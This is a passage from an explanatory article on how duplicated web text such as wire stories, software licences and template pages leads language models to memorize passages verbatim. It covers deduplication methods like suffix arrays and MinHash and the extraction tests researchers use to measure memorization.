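# How syndicated and boilerplate text in web corpora drives verbatim memorization

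## Repeated text on the web and what memorizing it means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents taken largely from the web. Much of what the model writes appears in none of those documents, but it can also reproduce software licences, Bible verses and passages of news reports word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization.

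The central claim in research on verbatim memorization is that repetition causes it. Models reproduce a passage far more often when the corpus holds many copies of it than when it holds one. Much of the repeated text on the web is routine, such as news agency reports, licences, legal notices and pages generated from templates. If the claim is right, developers can reduce memorization fairly easily by removing copies before training. The claim is harder to judge than it seems, though, partly because of how training works.

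### Next-token training

A model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what models memorize, describes the first stage of training, in which the model receives the opening of a document and has to predict the next token. The documents include books and, above all, web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. The repeated web text enters training at this first stage, before later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

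At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that this token would get a higher probability. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing. Leaving aside whatever stood before a passage on its page, the penalties over one pass through the corpus add up to

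$$L = -\sum_{x} n(x) \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x$ runs over the distinct passages, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it in the passage, and $n(x)$ is the copy count, the number of times the passage occurs. Nothing in the sum marks the 300th copy as a copy. If a notice occurs 300 times, the model trains on it 300 times in a single pass, and the notice weighs as much in the total as 300 different notices of the same length. Developers usually take a large corpus through training only once or a few times, so for most passages extra copies are the only route to more than a handful of exposures.

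The weight that repeated text gets in the formula isn't enough to predict how memorization grows with more copies. Once the model gives the right tokens a probability close to one, little penalty remains, so further copies change little. The copies are also scattered through the pass, and the large amount of other text between them pulls the parameters in other directions.

A long word-for-word match is also hard to produce, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that assigns each correct token a probability of 90 percent will produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 200 tries. At 99 percent, it will produce the passage about three times in five.

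### Where the copies come from

News agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters sell the same report to many outlets, which publish it with small changes. These articles are called wire copy. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how the changes arise in American newspapers. Wire services distributed stories from their own bureaus and from member papers, while syndicates sold columns to subscribers. Editors could alter a story at the wire service, at one of its local bureaus, and at the newspaper, which might cut the ending to fit the page.

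News outlets still republish text online. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, linked about one in five articles in a large sample of English-language news to a near-copy at another outlet. These included agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with a common owner, licensed columns and radio material, and press releases. In a labelled sample, every false match came from text such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. A news page can therefore contain repeated text both in the story and in the boilerplate around it.

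Boilerplate is standard text that recurs across documents with little or no change. The word comes from the newspaper trade. Suppliers used to ship metal printing plates of ready-made advertisements and syndicated columns to small local papers, and the plates got their nickname from the rolled steel used to make boilers.

Software licences require people who reuse the code to copy the licence text too. The *MIT License*, as listed in SPDX's catalogue of standard licences, lets anyone reuse a program on condition that the copyright and permission notices "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software", so every lawful reuse of the code makes another copy of the notice. The Free Software Foundation goes further with its own licence document, which anyone may distribute in verbatim copies, "but changing it is not allowed".

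Lawyers copy for a different reason, mostly to save time. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati (2025), in *The Form Knows Best*, suggest that many contract provisions are better understood as historical artifacts than as efficient design, because they are handed down through inherited forms and production pressure. But lawyers copy contract text much less exactly than licence text is copied. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) cites an estimate that in international company acquisitions about half the text of the provisions changes little or not at all. Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, traced agreements in a set of 12,000 back to the earlier deals their drafters had started from, and found that drafters routinely rewrite over half the text, often cosmetically. The two figures are roughly consistent, so a merger clause should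 have many near-copies and fairly few exact ones.

Public offices also reuse text. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) reports that official decisions fall into tight groups of similar documents, and attributes this to shared administrative templates, stock procedural phrases and legally prescribed wording.

Software also produces repeated text by filling in templates. A travel site, for example, can generate a page for every pair of airports at almost no cost per page. In C4, a widely used web corpus, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found two flight advertisements that matched except for the airports, countries, months and number of weekly flights (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*). Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found similar pages in RealNews, a corpus drawn from news sites, where one financial site had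 published near-identical notes on stock options with a different company and price in each (*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*). Some Wikipedia articles on small places in Virginia also open with the same sentence except for the place name.

The crawler also adds duplicates, because it revisits addresses and may find the same page at more than one address. Lee and colleagues note that the makers of C4 and RealNews left out pages with duplicate addresses, which removes copies from repeat visits but not copies of the same page at different addresses.

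### Exact duplicates, near-duplicates and templates

These causes leave different traces in a corpus. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | On one page | On another page |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | "All prices include sales tax. Delivery takes three to five days." | "All prices include sales tax. Delivery takes three to five days." |
| Near-duplicate | "HARROW BAY (Newsline) - The harbour will close on Monday for repairs, officials said." | "The harbour will close Monday for repairs, officials said." |
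| Template text | "Rooms in Aldford from $40 a night. Book your Aldford stay today!" | "Rooms in Penmoor from $55 a night. Book your Penmoor stay today!" |

A near-duplicate matches another document or passage except for small differences. Two pages built from the same template are usually near-duplicates because they differ only in fields such as names, dates and places. In contrast, editors may change a wire story anywhere.

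A search for identical strings finds the shop notice but misses the other two pairs. The number of copies therefore depends on what the person counting accepts as the same passage. The Aldford page occurs once if only exact copies count, or forty thousand times if every town's page on the site counts as a copy.

How much repetition a corpus contains also depends on whether you compare whole documents or passages. If ten thousand code files start with the same licence but contain different programs, no two files are duplicates, but the corpus has ten thousand copies of the licence. Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages from a corpus before training, therefore has to work at both levels. Lee and colleagues wrote separate tools for whole documents and for passages inside them.

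### What counts as memorized

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say a model has memorized a training passage if it gives that particular passage a higher probability than general predictability can explain. Extraction is the narrower notion of getting the model to output a passage it has memorized. The usual method is to prompt the model with the opening of the passage (the prefix) and check whether it outputs the rest (the suffix).

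A passage can be memorized but not extractable in practice. A model may give it a far higher probability than it would give unfamiliar text, but one still so low that nobody would ever see the passage in the model's output. It is easier to make the reverse mistake of assuming that a model has memorized whatever it outputs. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph will do so whether or not the paragraph was in its training data.

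The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes verbatim memorization more loosely, as a model's exact reproduction of training data, often as a result of heavy duplication. This definition is simpler to apply, but it includes matches that a model could have produced by ordinary good guessing. The stricter definition is more useful here because studying whether repetition causes memorization requires some way to rule out those guesses.

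Cooper and colleagues also treat near-duplicates as training text. If the corpus contains the harbour story without its dateline, the model has trained on the story, so it would be odd to treat the version with the dateline as unseen.

A model can learn a fact without memorizing verbatim any text that states it. Suppose a hundred articles report in a hundred different wordings that a certain bridge opened in 1931. A model trained on them may give the date when asked but be unable to reproduce any of the articles. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this factual memorization, and uses the term stylistic memorization for text that picks up the format and favourite phrases of a source but not its content. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model that has memorized a sentence stating a fact has memorized the fact too. They add that a model may infer a correct answer rather than recall it. For example,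 if one document names a student's supervisor and another names the supervisor's university, a model can work out where the student studies.

A model can also match text in the corpus by continuing an easy pattern. Almost any model will produce "Chapter 4" after "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3", so a match with a table of contents in the corpus is no evidence that the model memorized it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to sort matches into three categories: recitation of highly duplicated text, with a threshold of six duplicates; reconstruction of sequences that merely repeat or count upwards; and recollection of whatever remains. The rules are crude, as they more or less admit. The hotel page neither repeats nor counts, so it doesn't qualify as reconstruction, although most of it is predictable to anyone who knows the template.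 Hartmann and colleagues concede that there is no clear line yet between memorization and generalization.

### Repetition or predictability

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a search for memorized passages in OLMo-2-1B, a small model with a public training corpus. The model was given the first 25 tokens of documents from that corpus, and a passage counted as memorized if the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. Prominent among these passages were the notices that programmers paste at the top of files under the Apache License, a common software licence, along with other boilerplate such as "You've got family at Ancestry."

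Repetition easily explains why a model reproduces a licence notice verbatim, but so does predictability, since the notice is formulaic and has only one sensible continuation after the first few words. The two causes are hard to separate because people tend to copy formulaic writing. Training also links them, because a model trained on enough copies of the notice can predict it, and next-token training rewards correct prediction.

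To distinguish them, the same researchers removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 such passages from the training data, then trained another model to see whether it could still complete the passages. The design is sensible, but removing only verbatim copies leaves behind near-copies, such as the notice with a different year or a missing comma. A model that still completes the passage may have learned it from those. The passage would still count as training text by Cooper and colleagues' standard.

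Zhang and colleagues compare models trained with a given document against models trained without it, and call the document memorized if its presence makes a large difference to how well the models predict it. Removing one of thousands of copies of a licence notice makes hardly any difference, so that copy scores low even though a model may recite the notice perfectly. This is consistent with the claim that repetition drives memorization, because the score measures the effect of a single document rather than the combined effect of all the copies. A better way to study the combined effect is a matched comparison, which runs the same recitation test on similar text that was not in the training data to see how often a match turns up without memorization.

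### Whether the recital matters

Even if repetition turns out to cause verbatim memorization, a count of memorized passages would not distinguish a licence from a home address. Lee and colleagues say their own measurements do not separate unwanted text, such as phone numbers, from harmless common phrases or from text that people may want a model to know, such as a public figure's words.

Reciting a licence is about as harmless as verbatim reproduction can be, since the licence's owners want people to copy it. Wire stories have as many copies because outlets pay for them, and an agency may well object when a model reproduces one for free. Personal details are harder to sort, and their format gives little help. Hartmann and colleagues observe that an emergency service's phone number, which a model should be able to provide, has the same structure as a private one.

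The copy count also doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless memorization. If forty news sites print a press release that ends with its author's mobile number, the model trains on that number forty times, as often as on the stock paragraph about the company.

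## Finding and counting repeated text in a training corpus

Testing whether copies cause memorization requires counting them, but comparing every pair of documents takes too much computation. C4 has about 360 million documents, or some 65 quadrillion pairs. Developers mostly use two methods that avoid comparing them all. Exact substring search finds passages that recur word for word anywhere in a corpus, while MinHash finds whole documents that are nearly the same. Lee and colleagues wrote two tools, one for each method.

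### Exact substring search

Substring search works by sorting. The program joins all the documents into one long string. Every position in that string begins a suffix, which is the text from there to the end. A suffix array is the list of starting positions, put in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. The word "banana" has six:

| Starting position | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the row above |
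|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

The suffix array is the left-hand column. Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours in one pass down the list. The longest repeat in "banana" is "ana", which starts at positions 2 and 4. In a real corpus, ten thousand files with the same licence produce ten thousand suffixes that open with the licence text. These suffixes are next to each other in the sorted list, however far apart the files are in the corpus, so counting them gives the number of copies.

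People often write the same short phrase without copying it, so a search for repeated text needs a minimum match length. Lee and colleagues found that matches under 10 tokens were common. They inspected matches of 25 tokens, saw no accidental ones, and doubled that length to set a minimum of 50 for safety. Fifty tokens is usually 35 to 40 words of English.

The search takes a lot of storage but not much time. C4 is 350 gigabytes of text, and its suffix array takes up 1.5 terabytes. One large machine built the array in under 12 hours.

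### MinHash

MinHash starts by breaking each document into 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive words. "The harbour will close on Monday" contains two of them. The Jaccard index of two documents is the number of distinct 5-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Computing this for every pair would take too long, so the program estimates it from a short signature for each document. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same 5-gram. The program hashes all the 5-grams in a document and keeps only the smallest number. Each 5-gram that occurs in at least one of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents get the same minimum only if the 5-gram with that number occurs in both. The chance that their minima agree is therefore the Jaccard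 index, written $s$ below.

A single agreement is weak evidence, so Lee and colleagues use 9,000 hash functions and divide the resulting minima into $r = 450$ buckets of $b = 20$. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 minima agree in at least one bucket. For any one bucket this happens with probability $s^b$. All 450 buckets fail with probability $(1 - s^b)^r$, so the chance of a match is

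$$P = 1 - (1 - s^b)^r$$

The program can directly look up documents that share a bucket, without comparing the rest. The probability that two documents share at least one bucket rises from about 30 percent at a Jaccard index of 0.7 to more than 99 percent at 0.8.

Candidate pairs then face slower checks. Lee and colleagues compute the true Jaccard index, keep the pairs above 0.8, and compute the edit similarity of those:

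$$\text{EditSim}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDistance}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one document into the other, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the documents' lengths. A pair counts as near-duplicates if its edit similarity is also above 0.8. The program then joins matching pairs into clusters. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match.

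The design is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies, uses MinHash to find candidate near-copies, and checks those candidates by edit distance.

### A wire story and two of its copies

Suppose an agency sends out a 400-word story with 396 distinct 5-grams. One newspaper prints the whole story under a 60-word local introduction, which brings the total to 456. The Jaccard index is 396/456, or 0.87, and the chance that MinHash misses the pair is about one in a trillion. The edit similarity is also 0.87, so the pair passes every check.

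Another newspaper prints only the first 250 words. That version contains 246 of the original's 396 5-grams and no others, so the Jaccard index is 246/396, or 0.62. MinHash flags this pair about 3 percent of the time, and even then the check on the true Jaccard index rejects it. Substring search finds the copy because 250 identical words are far more than 50 tokens.

These percentages depend on the settings, and developers choose different ones. *Olmo 3* uses 26 buckets of 11 minima for its web pages (*Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model and its training corpus). The multilingual web corpus in *FineWeb2* (2025) uses 14 buckets of 8, and the collection of Polish texts from before 1918 in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses 8 buckets of 8. The formula gives these chances of a match before any further checks:

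| Buckets × minima per bucket | Shortened story (0.62) | Pair at 0.80 | Story with introduction (0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 × 20 | 3% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 26 × 11 | 13% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 14 × 8 | 27% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 16% | 77% | 96% |

So the definition of "near-duplicate" varies slightly between corpora, but in practice the totals seem fairly stable. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports running two MinHash programs with closely matched settings on 5.82 million Armenian documents. One flagged 22.4 percent of the documents and the other 23.5 percent. Their results differed mostly on borderline cases. The clusters that only one program found had a median Jaccard index of 0.62, the same as the shortened wire story.

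### Counts from C4 and RealNews

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four corpora, including LM1B, a collection of single sentences from news text, and Wiki-40B, which is drawn from Wikipedia.

| Corpus | Documents identified as near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

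RealNews is the most repetitive by either measure. LM1B's low figure in the last column means little because 90 percent of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens and could not match. Substring search also found a repeated passage in 77 percent of the C4 documents that MinHash marked for removal.

One 61-word passage about wedding decorations occurs 61,036 times in the C4 training data, and the largest cluster of near-duplicates holds 250,933 pages. Large clusters are rare, however. About 1.8 million clusters contain just two pages, and only 280 contain more than 5,000.

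C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for duplicates. C4's filter deleted repeated paragraphs, but it missed stock passages inside paragraphs that otherwise differed. RealNews's filter dropped any article whose first 100 characters matched those of an earlier one.

That check is badly suited to wire copy because outlets change the opening. Lee and colleagues give an example from LM1B of two entries that are identical except that one begins "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other begins "(AP) - New York officials say". A comparison of the first 100 characters would treat them as different texts. In RealNews itself, they found a Reuters report on motorcyclists in Southeast Asia twice, once starting at the dateline and once after a photo caption. The caption is longer than 100 characters, so the check compared it with the start of the story and found no match.

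### Agency copy in newspaper archives

Real wire copy can be much harder to match than the 400-word example. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, annotators read every front-page article that 973 American newspapers printed on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974, and grouped those that came from the same original. In the test set, paired articles had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. With Lee and colleagues' settings, MinHash would have less than a one in ten billion chance of flagging a pair with that index. Substring search would catch more pairs, but it would miss the 31 percent that had no run of 15 words in common.

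Scanning errors in old newsprint cause some of the missed copies, because one misread letter can change five 5-grams. Online news has no scanning errors, but the researchers found many missed copies there too. They had trained a neural network to give articles from the same source similar numerical representations, and they ran it on about 13 million online news articles from C4. The network put 902,019 articles into clusters, compared with 81,994 for MinHash. When they checked a sample of the clusters that only the network had found, 20 percent were wrong, often because one article was an updated version of another. The remaining gap is still large, but it would probably be smaller if their MinHash run had used 5-grams, as Lee and colleagues did, instead of 10-grams, which make matching stricter.

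*Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of network to 138 million front-page articles from 1878 to 1977. It found 2.7 million distinct wire articles, which newspapers had printed about 32 million times. These printings make up nearly a quarter of the front-page articles and average about 12 per story. The average is somewhat inflated because it leaves out stories with three or fewer printings, which were mostly duplicate scans of one newspaper.

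The network also grouped articles that came from local templates rather than a news agency, such as high-school football rosters and church service schedules. Silcock and colleagues used publication dates to remove them, because newspapers usually ran a wire story within hours of each other, whereas a roster template recurred on many dates and often in the same paper.

*Newswire* covers only front pages and keeps one version of each story. *Southern Newswires* (2025) describes a collection from the American South that covers entire newspapers and keeps the different versions of each story, so it is more useful for studying how copies vary.

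Old newspapers are also used as training data. A corpus for a Dutch language model, described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), includes 17.6 billion tokens from American Stories, the newspaper collection that *Newswire* draws on.

### Duplicated code

Programmers often copy whole files, so exact matching finds many duplicates in code. In *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, Popescu (2025) searched 514 million files from six public training datasets for code under strong copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. Popescu found 38 million exact duplicates of such code, about 7 percent of the files, even though the makers of some datasets had tried to select only permissively licensed projects. Selecting by project fails when someone has copied a copyleft file into a project with a different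 licence.

Popescu also collected the comments at the top of files, where programmers usually put licence notices. There were 171 million, including 16 million under copyleft licences and another 11 million that discouraged unauthorized copying. These figures show how common notices are, but not how many files share the same wording. The count of duplicate files is a minimum, because a single changed character prevents an exact match. Popescu also found near-duplicates of copyleft code in The Stack V2, one of the largest code datasets.

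### Counts from newer web corpora

Recent corpora start with far more duplication than C4. *Olmo 3* began with 38.7 billion English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Removing exact copies cut the number of pages by 67 percent. MinHash then removed 23 percent of the remaining pages, and a search for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes removed 14 percent of the remaining text. The final corpus had 9.7 billion pages.

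Most of the difference from C4 comes from how the developers collected the pages. C4 uses a single snapshot of Common Crawl, and its makers had already removed some duplicates before Lee and colleagues counted. *Olmo 3* combines 104 snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so a page that stayed online for years can appear dozens of times. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus selected for educational content, which MinHash reduced from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion.

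Removing near-duplicate documents leaves a lot of repeated text in the remaining documents. Wang and colleagues split a corpus into lines after MinHash deduplication, replaced numbers with placeholders, and counted identical lines. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1 percent of the text. When they split it into sentences instead, the figure was 16.7 percent. Most of this highly repeated text was page templates, menus, advertisements, and copyright and licence statements. Passages with few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted articles.

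Other collections follow the same pattern. In the web-heavy corpus behind *K2-V2* (2025), clusters of 1,000 or more near-duplicates usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions, or other template text. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports 85 clusters of more than 1,000 repeated paragraphs in a collection of scanned books, mostly badly scanned tables or boilerplate that earlier cleaning had missed. In *DOCKET* (2026), which covers 10.79 million public comments on proposed US regulations, the repeated text is mostly form letters. Almost all distinct comments have no near-copy, but 20.3 percent of submissions fall into 424 clusters of at least 1,000.

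News agency stories don't reach these copy counts. In the hand-labelled newspapers, no article appeared more than 200 times, and the average reproduced article appeared about six times. Online outlets may copy more, but a wire story would need a very large number of subscribers to reach the 61,036 copies of one wedding blurb. If memorization depends only on the number of copies, models should be much more likely to memorize boilerplate than most news.

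Counts for passages with only a few copies are less reliable. Developers often divide a large corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, so copies in different shards never meet. If the copies of a passage fall at random into $N$ shards, a given copy is alone in its shard with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of copies. *Olmo 3* used 56 shards for its substring search. A passage with two copies would escape notice about 98 percent of the time, while a passage with 300 copies would have less than 1 percent of them alone in a shard. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by hashing each line or sentence and adding up the matches across the whole corpus.

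A search for repeated text can also miss copies held in separate collections. Van Oort and colleagues did not compare documents across the collections in their corpus, and they warn that three sets of Dutch government documents may include the same document several times.

### Text that escapes both methods

Short notices are the easiest to miss. If two 1,000-word files open with the same 100-word licence notice and have nothing else in common, their Jaccard index is only about 0.05, so only substring search finds the notice. A one-line copyright statement is too short even for substring search. Van Oort and colleagues include more than 750,000 Dutch court rulings in their dataset, and these rulings share section titles and use similar wording to begin and end sections. Many of those phrases are probably under 50 tokens, so a search with a 50-token minimum would miss them.

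Detection can also miss template text, because one changed word alters up to five 5-grams. Two 100-word pages that differ in four evenly spaced words are 96 percent identical, but their Jaccard index is only 0.66, and no unchanged stretch is long enough for substring search. Pages that differ in one or two words pass the 0.8 threshold, so a chain of such pages may still bring a whole site into one cluster. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes masking numbers, punctuation and links before comparing paragraphs in a set of South Slavic corpora. This partial remedy helps with prices and dates, but not with the names of towns.

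Paraphrases and translations share few or no 5-grams with the original. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that even two editions of the same book can fail to match when one is a clean transcription and the other is a scan in old Polish spelling. A neural network can recover some of these cases. The network from *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* found 2,326 clusters in a set of patents from C4, many of them machine-translated into English, compared with 339 for MinHash.

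How much these gaps matter depends on the reason for counting. Leaving a French translation out of a count of verbatim copies does little harm, because training on it doesn't teach a model to predict the English sentence word for word. Training on a lightly edited copy of a wire story does teach this, and both methods can miss that copy if the edits are frequent enough.

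## Testing whether a model has memorized a passage

A copy count shows how often a model trained on a passage, but determining whether the model memorized it requires testing the model. The standard test is to prompt the model with a prefix from the corpus and check whether it outputs exactly the 50 tokens that follow it.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it directly follows some $k$-token prefix $p$ in the training data and the model, given $p$, outputs $s$ under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same output. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789" under greedy decoding, the number is extractable with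 four words of context.

The definition lets the tester choose the prefix and suffix lengths, and other researchers have questioned its use of greedy decoding and exact matches. All of these choices change the result, some by a lot.

### Prefix length

Carlini and colleagues tested a model with 6 billion parameters on passages from its training corpus, the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books and code. The share of passages that were extractable rose from 33 percent with 50 tokens of context to 65 percent with 450. They had deliberately picked many heavily duplicated passages, so neither figure is an estimate of how much of the Pile the model memorized. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7 percent of the time.

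A longer prefix helps because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. A copyright line with a year could precede any of dozens of licences, but three sentences of the MIT License are almost always followed by the rest of that licence. A test with a short prefix can therefore miss text that the model has memorized. This is as much a problem for an auditor checking what the training data contains as for someone trying to extract it.

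The prefix doesn't always have to match the training text exactly. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab reports that a model completed the first sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly even when the prompt replaced the Dursleys with the Weasleys or changed the house number to twenty-one. That sentence is unusually famous, but the result suggests that a tester doesn't need to know which version of a wire story the model trained on.

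With repeated text, where the prefix starts also matters. The text above a licence notice differs from file to file, so a long prefix that begins before the notice matches only one copy. Starting the prefix inside the notice avoids this.

Testers can also let the model write without a prefix and search its output for corpus text. This is closer to what an ordinary user might see, but it finds very little memorized text. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, found about 600 memorized examples from a 40-gigabyte corpus. By prompting with prefixes, they estimated that a 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile.

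### Suffix length

A model can often guess a short suffix without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues ran the greedy test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with suffixes of every length from 1 to 50 tokens. They used Wikipedia passages from the training data and similar passages from articles dated after training ended. With a one-token suffix, the model was right on 65 percent of the training passages and 58 percent of the new ones, so the test mostly measured ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.02 percent.

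Some researchers count matches of as few as five words as extraction, a practice Cooper and colleagues reject. The usual minimum of 50 tokens excludes a good deal of boilerplate, since a one-line copyright statement or a delivery notice may have only 20. Testing such short texts means using a short suffix, which makes the result hard to interpret without a comparison to unseen text.

### Greedy and sampled output

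Chatbots usually sample each token at random according to its probability, often from a shortlist of the most likely tokens, rather than decoding greedily. The same prompt can therefore produce the memorized suffix on one try and something else on the next.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the yes-or-no test with the probability of the suffix. Nobody has to sample thousands of outputs to get it. The tester feeds the whole passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each correct token given the tokens before it, and multiplies. If $q$ is the resulting probability of the suffix, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is

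$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

and solving this for $n$ gives the number of tries needed for any chosen level of certainty. The table assumes, for simplicity, that every token in a 50-token suffix has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the suffix | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |

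Greedy decoding would reproduce the suffix in all four rows, because a token with a probability above one half is always the most likely one. The standard test would therefore count the passage in the last row as memorized, even though a user sampling from the model would practically never see the suffix.

The opposite error is also common. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, another model trained on the Pile. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix. It ranked the next correct token second, so greedy decoding picked a different token there and never returned to the original text. The full suffix still had a probability of 16.2 percent, so a user who samples would see it about once in six tries.

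In a test of Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the passages. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens could eventually produce 9.04 percent, but this can take an enormous number of tries. If a passage counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, sampling takes more than 17 tries to match the greedy rate. The two methods can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under sampling for any given number of tries.

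### Near-verbatim matches

An output fails the exact test if a single comma in 50 tokens is misplaced. This is a weakness with wire copy, because a model trained on forty edited versions of a story may well output a mixture that matches none of them exactly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the suffix. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact suffix a probability of 0.1431 and two slightly different versions probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. The model therefore produces the passage almost word for word more than a third of the time, but the greedy test failed on it because the most likely output was one of the altered versions.

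Changing up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possible near matches, too many to score individually. Sampling works but is slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples. The March 2026 method uses beam search instead. At each step, the program extends a small set of partial continuations with likely next tokens and keeps the 20 or so most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the suffix. This sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all near matches, and computing it takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the method found 2.57 percent of passages extractable with a probability of at least 0.001, compared with 1.42 percent for exact matches.

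Tests that tolerate small edits can mislead on template text. Changing five tokens turns the hotel page for Aldford into the one for Penmoor, so a near match may show that the model knows the template without showing that it memorized either page. Exact tests have a related problem, because when the same opening has several continuations in the corpus, the model may produce one that the tester isn't checking for. Among passages with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8 percent of the model's outputs matched the suffix they were looking for, but 32.6 percent matched text that followed the same prefix somewhere in the corpus.

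### Text a model can complete without having seen it

Boilerplate is the hardest case for all of these tests because a model may match 50 tokens exactly by predicting stock wording, even if that exact passage was not in its training data.

Carlini and colleagues tested how often a model could complete a passage without having memorized it by giving their prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them correctly, compared with 40 percent for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. The gap is strong evidence that most of the Pile-trained model's correct completions came from memorization. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

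The check works less well for boilerplate because GPT-2's corpus also came from the web, where common licences and notices are widespread. When GPT-2 completes a common phrase, the phrase may be predictable, or GPT-2 may have memorized it from its own corpus. Comparison with a second web-trained model can't show which.

The Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which a model reproduced a passage it had not memorized. The researchers gave Pythia 6.9B the start of a list of medical abbreviations, and it wrote out the next few entries exactly as they appear in the Pile, where the passage occurs only once. A checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before the model reached the passage gave the same output, so the match was not evidence that the model had memorized the passage from that single exposure.

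The match therefore did not depend on that passage. The abbreviations have standard expansions, which the model had probably learned from other medical documents. A copy count of one was accurate for the whole passage but badly misleading for its parts. Much boilerplate is also made up of familiar parts.

### Matched comparison

To distinguish memorization from guessing, researchers can compare how often a model reproduces text it was trained on with how often it reproduces similar text it has not seen. Earlier researchers ran such checks, but mostly as an informal safeguard. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with emails from an unrelated spam-filtering dataset. The unseen emails were almost never reproduced, but they came from a different source, so the two sets were fairly loosely matched.

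*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, from July 2026, turns the comparison into a formal test. The tester collects $N$ control passages of the same type, format and length that were not in the training data, and scores them in exactly the same way as the suspected passage. The score is normally the probability of the suffix. The tester then computes

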